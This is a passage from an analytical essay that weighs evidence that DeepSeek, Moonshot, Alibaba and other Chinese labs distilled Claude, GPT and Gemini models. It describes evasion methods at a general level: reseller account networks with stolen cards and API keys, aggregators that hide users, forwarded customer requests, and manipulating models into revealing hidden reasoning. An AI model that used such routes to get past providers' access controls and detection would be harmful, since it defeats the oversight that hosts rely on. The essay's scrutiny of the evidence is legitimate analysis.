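The figure of 12.1 million exchanges is harder to interpret. Anthropic counts them all as distillation, but a company could forward a request simply to give its customer a better answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude's responses as training data. It can see from its logs what DeepSeek asked and received, but not how much DeepSeek kept. The attribution may also be less certain than the figure suggests, because proxy networks serve several companies at once. Some accounts in a pool that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The July traffic is not evidence about how R1 was trained, because R1 was already eighteen months old by then.

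### The American agencies' list

The US government has also accused DeepSeek of distilling American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September 2026) says that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, to produce training data for models including R1. It calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because that figure leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

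The agencies then list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, a general-purpose model with the same base as R1. Most of the listed models did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so they could not have been used to train the original versions. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both, so the table below matches ten of the listed models with the first version of R1 or V3 released at least four weeks after them. Four weeks is a generous assumption about how quickly a developer could collect answers, filter them and finish a new model.

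| Models on the agencies' list | Release | First R1 or V3 version at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | the original V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March–April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
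| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't quite match the names of any OpenAI products. The first could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, also released in April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models existed when R1 came out.

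R1-0528, the May 2025 update to R1, fits the agencies' account best. It falls within their period, and by then DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7, both Gemini previews and the small GPT-4.1 models. V3-0324 came out barely late enough to have used Claude 3.7. The later entries make sense only if "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2. In that case, the agencies' end date of mid-2025 must be wrong, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not released until the end of September 2025.

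Perhaps the agencies merged evidence from several periods under one heading, or listed every model they had seen DeepSeek use and gave the dates carelessly. The accusation could still be true, but an error like this lowers confidence in the document. Readers have to take the entry on DeepSeek on trust, because it gives no number of accounts or requests and doesn't explain how the agencies connected the activity to the company.

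For the original R1, the only candidates on the list are GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini. The list doesn't include o1. GPT-4o was far worse than R1 at competition mathematics, so R1 can't have got that ability by imitating GPT-4o's solutions. GPT-4o could still have written general answers or graded R1's. The skills that the NSA, CISA and the FBI say DeepSeek extracted are mostly general ones, including legal work, creative writing, question answering and coaching. Their summary says that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the only skill they list that mentions it is "writing using CoT [chain-of-thought] drafts".

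### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had trained on the web and so had taken in any AI-generated text already there.

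*DeepSeek-R1* gives this answer in more detail. The engineers write that they did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the "cooldown", the final phase of pretraining, and that all the data in that phase came from web crawling. They add that V3's base model had seen a lot of reasoning in mathematical and programming text, so it could produce plausible attempts at a problem, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the good ones.

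DeepSeek also explains that R1's first reasoning examples came from R1-Zero, and that it then used V3 to tidy the text, partly because R1-Zero tended to mix languages. The original preprint from January 2025 was vaguer. In a passage reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it lists "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers" among the approaches DeepSeek had explored, without saying which models. Anyone who already suspected DeepSeek could reasonably have read "models" as including OpenAI's.

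DeepSeek's denial, as Scientific American reports it, covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It doesn't cover other companies' models, answers without long reasoning, or the use of an outside model as a grader. DeepSeek's statement that it used only web pages and e-books applies to the base model before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't cover the non-reasoning data that R1 reused from V3's fine-tuning. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI companies on what they disclose, gave DeepSeek no credit for describing how it acquired its data, in part because the path from V3 to R1 was still not fully clear. It did give credit for the description of synthetic data, since the Nature version of the R1 paper explains how DeepSeek's own models produced it. A critic of the Nature paper also complains, in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, of opaque training data and results that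 are hard to reproduce.

Huan Sun of Ohio State University called DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested to him that DeepSeek would not have needed them. This is a good argument against the view that R1 must have copied o1, but DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's outputs to save time.

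DeepSeek has said much less about the accusations of 2026. Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) both report that the company did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the agencies' advisory. China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless, described distillation as common practice among AI companies, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, and an embassy spokesman told Shepard that the charges were a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI.

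None of these official statements addresses a specific allegation, such as the relayed customer requests or the accounts that Anthropic says it traced to researchers. The ministry's point about common practice is a weak defense, since the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms of use. The ministry could have made a better argument by pointing to the impossible dates in the advisory.

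### Deliberate collection or web contamination?

Since any developer who crawls the web will pick up some ChatGPT answers by accident, a piece of evidence supports the charge against DeepSeek only if it is more likely under deliberate collection than under crawling alone. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(W \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid W)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(W)}$$

where $D$ is deliberate collection, $W$ is web contamination alone and $E$ is the evidence. The first fraction on the right shows how far the evidence should shift the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of deliberately distilled models would show some quirk, and so would 50% of models that had only picked up ChatGPT text from the web. Seeing the quirk would then multiply the odds of deliberate collection by just 1.2.

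The best-known quirk is that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This is decent evidence that V3 trained on ChatGPT's text, but almost no evidence of how DeepSeek got that text. Mahmood treats the quirk as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled. But a language model learns what to call itself from its training text, and the web contains many conversations in which an AI assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek says that its crawl included such answers. A developer collecting outputs on purpose could also remove most mentions of the name with a simple text search, and answers to mathematics problems would rarely contain it anyway.

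Style is a little more informative. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (Gudibande et al., 2023) showed that a student model closely picks up its teacher's formatting and tone, so a resemblance in style is some evidence of distillation. The developer of SpeechMap, an evaluation tool, said that R1-0528's reasoning traces resembled those of Google's Gemini. iAfrica, which reports this, cautions that similarity doesn't prove misuse, since many AI models repeat phrases that are now all over the web.

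That objection is weaker here than it is for V3 and ChatGPT. R1-0528 used the same base model as the original R1, and DeepSeek had finished that base by December 2024, before Google released Gemini 2.5. Web text in the base model's training can't explain a new resemblance to Gemini 2.5. If R1's style did move towards Gemini between January and May 2025, the cause must lie in the later training, where developers choose their data much more deliberately. Gemini 2.5 is also on the agencies' list, and the dates fit. The case for distillation is stronger for R1-0528 than for the original R1, but it still depends on an informal observation, and two models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning may sound alike without any copying.

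A formal similarity study would make such observations more precise. Researchers typically train a program to recognise which company's model wrote a text, then give it text from the suspect model. A high match with OpenAI's models could reflect copying, shared web data or the list of companies the program had to choose from. Repeating the test on successive versions of the suspect model would be more revealing, particularly if a resemblance to a new American model appeared shortly after that model's release and was missing from other companies' models trained on similar web data. Even this would show only where the training text originally came from, not who collected it.

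Anthropic's account records describe accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests to Claude. If Anthropic is right to attribute this activity to DeepSeek, contamination of crawled web data can't explain it. The requests also point to training as the purpose, because they included grading tasks and asked Claude to write out its reasoning. But the records don't show what happened to the answers after they left Anthropic's servers. Finding out whether DeepSeek trained on them, and which model benefited, would require DeepSeek's training data or a trace of the answers in a finished model.

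Accusers could look for that trace by planting harmless but distinctive patterns in the answers they send to suspicious accounts. If the patterns later appeared in a DeepSeek model, but not in other models trained on similar web data, an ordinary web crawl would be an unlikely explanation. Anthropic describes no such match for DeepSeek. An outside auditor could also check the attribution by examining the logs in confidence, without Anthropic revealing its detection methods to those it is trying to detect.

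Some deliberate use of OpenAI's outputs wouldn't appear even in good logs. A developer can download collections of ChatGPT conversations that other people have made public, as Gudibande and colleagues did for their experiments, and deliberately train on them. OpenAI's records would show only the original users, and the finished model might look just like one that had picked up the same conversations from a web crawl.

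## How outputs are collected at scale

Public collections of ChatGPT conversations are free, but they go out of date, and their questions were not chosen to suit a particular student model. A developer who wants fresh answers from the newest models needs access to them, which Anthropic does not sell in China. American companies and agencies describe several ways around the restriction. Most involve activity that the host can see and block, but a developer who buys conversations that other people have already had leaves the host almost nothing to detect.

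### Resellers, clouds and shared accounts

According to Anthropic, Chinese developers generally reach Claude through resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or uses stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to a model. It then passes its customers' requests through these accounts. A committee investigation described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that free, open-source relay tools were central to the trade. People had made about 11,000 modified copies of two of the public code repositories it examined.

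The host can refuse these requests, but first it has to notice that seemingly unrelated accounts are working together. Resellers make this difficult. Anthropic describes one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and Just Security adds that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Stolen keys are another problem, because the account has a genuine history and closing it cuts off the rightful owner.

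Distillers also spread their requests across cloud platforms, which sell access to several developers' models, and aggregators, which put many models behind a single account. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that aggregators automatically obscure information about the user, and that distillers have software that switches to another route when a host blocks one. When a host can't tell who is behind an aggregator's traffic, it needs the aggregator's help to identify the customer.

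Some services also promise business customers that nobody will store their requests. In one case, which involved virus research rather than distillation, Anthropic found a platform using such a service to hide its users' requests. Anthropic's biology filter still blocked a dangerous request as it arrived. Distillation is harder to catch by filtering individual requests, because the host can only recognise it by comparing many of them.

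A simpler method is to buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among a team of engineers. Because a subscription has a fixed price, heavy use lowers the cost of each answer. It also makes the account stand out, and the agencies advise hosts to look for subscribers whose usage is out of proportion to their plan and for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit.

### Other people's conversations

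A company with its own chatbot has a steady supply of real user questions that it can send to another company's model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, did this without telling its customers, much as DeepSeek is said to have done. Moonshot allegedly presented Claude's answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training.

In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests from 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, well within what an ordinary user might send. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged around 860 requests per account on its busiest day. A per-account usage limit might therefore have caught Alibaba's campaign, but it would have missed Moonshot's.

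Forwarded questions also come from many different people, so they lack the repetitive wording that Anthropic calls a hallmark of distillation. But they can still reveal the operation. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi whether a person filmed by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, and the question went to Claude.

Xiaomi allegedly used a delayed version of the same method. It is said to have saved sessions in which users received answers from its own MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to make training data. Most of the replays began as a free trial of one model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial, and later extended it, to collect more sessions from foreign developers. The timing fits, but companies also extend free trials for ordinary commercial reasons.

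A developer can also buy saved conversations instead of querying the host's model. Resellers and apps between users and Claude can keep copies of the conversations they relay, and Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that this is much harder to prevent because the people who had the conversations were legitimate users. The host at least has a chance to block an unauthorised reseller beforehand, but it has no reason to block a licensed app with customers in permitted countries. It could forbid such apps to sell their logs, but it would have trouble detecting sales.

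MiniMax, another Chinese developer, allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to harvest conversations. If so, MiniMax's paying customers are also supplying its training data. The choice of models is weak evidence, though, because people in China can easily get Chinese models elsewhere, so any reseller would focus on models that are hard to get there. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but MiniMax would have reason to hide an unauthorised resale business even if it kept no logs.

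### What Anthropic has counted

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. Google also said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property in coordinated campaigns (Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The table gives Anthropic's figures for companies other than DeepSeek. "Agentic" work means longer tasks in which a model uses tools and takes several steps by itself.

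| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | not stated; published February 2026 | over 3.4 million | hundreds | agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | not stated; published February 2026 | over 13 million | no separate figure | agentic coding, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 | coding, grading and cleaning of training data |
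| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | reasoning traces, agentic work, software engineering |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | reasoning traces |
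| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | reasoning traces, grading, cyber skills |

The two Alibaba rows overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so they should not be added together. The first comes from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June, which Music Business Worldwide reported in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. According to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had accused one of China's large technology conglomerates.

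If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place before 6 June. The other 122 million or more would have followed over the next eight weeks, an average of about 2.2 million a day, which is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Most of the campaign would then have happened after Anthropic had discovered it and complained to the Senate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later identified more of the May traffic as Alibaba's.

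The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The letter gives a total of almost 25,000, while the September report gives nearly 5,000 for one pool and no figure for the other. The report also says that more than 3,500 accounts produced the busiest day's traffic.

Moonshot's two rows don't overlap, because Anthropic published the first figure before the second period began. Without the June letter, the table adds up to about 194 million exchanges, more than three-quarters of them Alibaba's. Even this total may be inaccurate, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the traffic from the accounts that Alibaba shared with DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

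An exchange also doesn't necessarily produce a training example. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba's engineers used Claude to help build their own training systems, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 151 million includes those requests.

The US agencies' list leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime but includes StepFun, which the agencies accuse of using Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model. The agencies give only rough totals for all six companies combined, in the billions of tokens and millions of exchanges.

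Some of their entries are also odd. They say the models Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can run without an OpenAI account. They also say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. That entry makes sense only if "M2" includes later versions.

### From accounts to a company

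A host that finds thousands of coordinated accounts still has to work out who is using them. Anthropic relied on the same kinds of evidence against Moonshot as it did against DeepSeek. It says that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic it attributed to MiniMax with MiniMax's public product plans. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many customers switch quickly to a better model, so the switch does little to identify who sent the traffic. The match with MiniMax's plans is more useful evidence, because an unrelated customer would have no reason to follow MiniMax's release schedule.

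Some of the accused companies may have made their distillation much easier to trace by using Claude to build the systems for it. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor its training runs. A host with records of that work could see how the answers were used, which account data can't show. This might explain how Anthropic can say that Claude's reasoning went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, although it doesn't give its evidence.

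Without the metadata, outsiders can't judge how distinctive the matches are, how many accounts Anthropic included by mistake, or whether it removed the requests of a reseller's other customers before counting. An accused company also can't easily rebut a match it has never seen. Agreement between the accusers has been weaker evidence since April 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging information about distillation.

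OpenAI disclosed even less when it made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September 2026. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models that is hidden from users. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

The activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from about 4,000 users, or about two requests per user per day on average. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. The volume is far smaller than Anthropic's figures, but OpenAI counted only attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, not every exchange that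 might have served as training data.

OpenAI says that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, and that it doesn't know whether the rest was related. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop it was withholding further details for security reasons. It also didn't say how many of the users were linked to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

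Independent researchers were testing a related weakness in early July, at about the time OpenAI first noticed the campaign. They can't account for the thousands of users at the end of the month, but their work shows that people other than competitors send requests like these. OpenAI's case against Moonshot therefore depends on the evidence connecting the core cluster to the company, which OpenAI has kept private.

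### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most public dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open language model yet, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. It trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest models Anthropic and OpenAI offered at the time.

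Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, and that this let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in September, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Neither statement included figures or documents.

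Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, the safety document that accompanies a new model, on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 appeared. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, too early for Fable to have contributed. Even if this is right, Moonshot could have continued training K3 after the evaluations began. Five weeks is far too short to pretrain a model of K3's size on Fable's answers, but it could be enough to collect some for the last stages of fine-tuning. It is therefore plausible that Moonshot used Fable's answers to finish K3, but very hard to believe that K3's basic abilities came from them.

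Suspicion began before Kratsios wrote anything, when a screenshot circulated of K3 introducing itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. As with DeepSeek's V3 and ChatGPT, a model can learn this from the web. K3 could also have learned it from older versions of Claude, which Anthropic had in February accused Moonshot of distilling, so we can't infer anything about Fable in particular from it.

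Anthropic's later allegation suggests another explanation, which doesn't involve training. Moonshot had promised K3's weights for 27 July, so anyone testing the model before then was relying on a hosted service. If Moonshot was sending some of its customers' requests to Claude then, a few of the people who thought they were questioning K3 may have been talking to Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether requests for K3 were among those forwarded. Repeating Greenblatt's test on the downloaded weights would rule out this explanation, but it wouldn't rule out the web as the source.

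The government claims that K3 was distilled from Fable, but Anthropic, which owns Fable, has so far published nothing to show this. Its September report says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests in its ten-day example to Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and the report's account of Moonshot mentions neither Fable nor K3. The report also says that only one of its misuse cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That case appears to be Zhipu's, since Anthropic describes Zhipu trying to obtain Fable's cyber skills and giving up. The government may have other sources, and Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a reseller without Anthropic noticing.

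Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on Kratsios's accusation, but in July it denied creating K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that the US had published no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The objection about evidence is fair, but the innovations don't settle much, because a company can invent a better design and still train it on a competitor's answers.

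### Beijing's answers

The Chinese government has answered these accusations in the same general terms as the ones against DeepSeek. In April 2026, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* covered a White House memo on distillation, and the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In its reply to the agencies' advisory in September, the Commerce Ministry also said the accusations had no basis in law, eSecurity Planet reports.

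The ministry's remark that American companies distil too has some support. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need to disguise itself to use them.

Using stolen cards and API keys is a crime almost anywhere, but Anthropic mostly attributes the thefts to the resellers. A Chinese developer could reply that it had paid for a service and did not know how the reseller obtained its accounts. MiniMax could not use that defence if it really owns the reseller, and the defence would not explain why Moonshot kept its own customers uninformed.

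## How much of the open models' capability came this way

Even if every allegation about resellers, stolen keys and forwarded questions is true, it doesn't follow that Chinese open-weight models owe much of their ability to American ones. That would be true only if companies collected the outputs, trained on them, and ended up with models that would otherwise have been much weaker or come much later. A company could collect millions of answers, train on some of them, and still end up with nearly the model it would have built anyway.

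Most of the evidence that companies collected outputs comes from the accusers' account records. There is more independent evidence that Chinese developers train on such outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an investigation published in The Straits Times. It found companies and universities using OpenAI's models and other American tools to build training data for Qwen and other models. Most of this work was aimed at smaller models, and Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The best-known sceptics also accept that large Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, but they doubt that it makes much difference.

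### Core strategy or head start

The US government takes the strongest position. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and say it significantly shortens their timelines and cuts their costs. In February 2026, Anthropic made the more moderate claim that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models.

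The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but they do not compare a model trained on American models' outputs with one trained without them. The scale suggests that the companies found the outputs valuable, though that may be only because using them saved money.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, is the most prominent sceptic. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026), he wrote that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining. After the technology analyst Ben Thompson claimed that distillation was taking place during reinforcement learning and becoming more important, Lambert argued nearly the opposite in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (mid-2026).

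Lambert's argument depends on the order of the training stages. A teacher's text is most useful in supervised fine-tuning, soon after pretraining, where it gives the student its first examples of how to reason. The developer still has much to do after that, including generating and filtering more examples and running extensive reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing, and another company's model can't do it for the student. A teacher could still grade them, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek. But he thinks the numbers were too small to matter, and that a model like Claude Fable 5 would be too expensive to use this way.

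*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at the American developer Zyphra, makes the same argument. It describes distilled text as mostly "cold-start" data and says the big gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Zyphra also distils other models, and Lambert says Olmo 3's synthetic data is arguably distillation. Both sceptics therefore have some interest in distillation remaining acceptable, just as Anthropic has an interest in the opposite.

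The growth of reinforcement learning can also support the accusers, because it gives Chinese companies more to copy. American companies now use more than half their computing for it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. If an American model learns a skill through expensive trial and error, its reasoning traces show that skill, and a Chinese company can train on them without paying for the trial and error itself.

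The dispute is partly about how much of what a teacher model gains from reinforcement learning can pass to a student through text. DeepSeek's experiments with Qwen2.5-32B support the accusers, since distilling R1 into that model worked far better than training it directly with reinforcement learning. But the distilled model still performed worse than R1, and the companies accused of distilling Claude train much larger models, for which reinforcement learning works better.

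Lambert makes a large exception for areas where American models are far ahead. There, a set of answers from a leading model can be very useful to a developer getting started. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of physics problems. In February he also singled out Claude's skill at agentic work, which no other model then quite matched. Distillation might therefore add little to a model's overall score but still let its developer acquire a particular skill months earlier.

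The sceptics and the US government disagree most directly about Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on Fable 5's answers, whereas Lambert says the timing means Fable 5 probably had no impact. Both could be nearly right if Moonshot collected the answers but had too little time for the long sequence of steps that Lambert says must follow the first fine-tuning.

### How much text changed hands

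Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. If the average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, the largest figure, for Alibaba, comes to about 302 billion tokens. Lambert's February estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long agentic tasks. The table uses both assumptions and, for scale, compares the lower totals with the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports using to pretrain V3.

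| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | As a share of V3's pretraining | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February report) | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.18% | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba (May–July) | 151 million | 302 billion | 2.0% | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

The right-hand column may count the same text many times, because agentic software usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. Suppose a task takes 20 exchanges and each adds 1,000 new tokens. The exchanges then contain 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 tokens and so on, for a total of 210,000 and an average of 10,500. Only 20,000 of those tokens are new, or 1,000 per exchange. If Lambert's range includes the resent text, 2,000 tokens may be closer to what a developer could learn from. Developers also discard much of their data.

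Even 302 billion tokens is a small fraction of 14.8 trillion, but fine-tuning and pretraining tokens aren't equivalent. Most pretraining text has little to do with solving a hard problem or using a tool, whereas every fine-tuning example demonstrates behaviour the developer wants. Fine-tuning also comes after the model has learned language and many facts, so it can teach the model to use that knowledge.

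Alibaba reports pretraining the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned the models it distilled from R1 on roughly 9 to 13 billion tokens, counting repeated passes, which is less than 0.1% of that. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. But the same examples would have done very little for a model without that pretraining.

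Other fine-tuning sets make a better comparison. Olmo 3's contained 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects suggests that ten times as many would be reasonable. Even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's total is larger than the Olmo 3 set and Alibaba's is 15 times larger. Both are big enough to affect a model substantially. Lambert accepts that the volumes Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model, but adds that adapting the data is itself a research problem.

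DeepSeek's 0.3 billion tokens are only about 7% of the data it used for its R1 students. Lambert calls 150,000 exchanges barely enough for a substantial experiment, and expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4. The small number alone doesn't prove this, since the s1 team got a large improvement from 1,000 examples. But their student was an ordinary chat model that hadn't learned long reasoning, while DeepSeek had been building strong reasoning models for a year. Lambert is probably right about V4, at least for the exchanges in Anthropic's February figure. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July 2026 can't have helped the original V4 either, because DeepSeek released it in April.

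### What DeepSeek achieved without a teacher

The best evidence of independent ability is R1-Zero, R1's predecessor. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on problems whose answers a program could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the required format, without showing it example solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1 went through several further training stages, including fine-tuning on prepared examples, and scored 79.8%. An outside teacher model could have contributed to those stages, but it could have added little more to the score on this test. It could have helped more with R1's writing, since writing was R1-Zero's weak point.

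DeepSeek published R1-Zero's weights, so anyone can check its scores. Outsiders can't confirm how DeepSeek trained it, although other laboratories have since used the same general method successfully.

The more serious caveat is that the base model's web data contained ChatGPT answers, which may have helped V3's base model reach its initial score of 15.6%. That starting ability matters because reinforcement learning can only reward a correct attempt if the model sometimes makes one. The ChatGPT answers can hardly account for the 62 points gained through reinforcement learning, since GPT-4o scored lower on this test than the base model. A cleaner experiment would repeat the reinforcement learning on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

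R1-Zero also provides little evidence about the skills that Anthropic's later reports mention most. A program can check a mathematics answer instantly, but an agent may work for hours on a task with many acceptable results. Building thousands of such tasks is slow and expensive, and a company that had Claude do it would save much more than DeepSeek could have saved on competition problems. That Chinese developers could learn mathematical reasoning on their own in early 2025 therefore doesn't show that they learned everything else that way.

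Some of the open models' progress has nothing to do with training data. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which argues that China depends too heavily on American ideas, still credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in research on making models efficient. Its example is DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention. As a language model writes, it normally keeps two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, in memory for every earlier token. DeepSeek's design stores a much smaller compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. This frees memory, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

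DeepSeek published the design in May 2024, before US agencies say its distillation campaign began. Claude's answers to ordinary questions wouldn't have revealed it anyway. Such efficiency matters a lot to companies with few chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### How far behind the open models are

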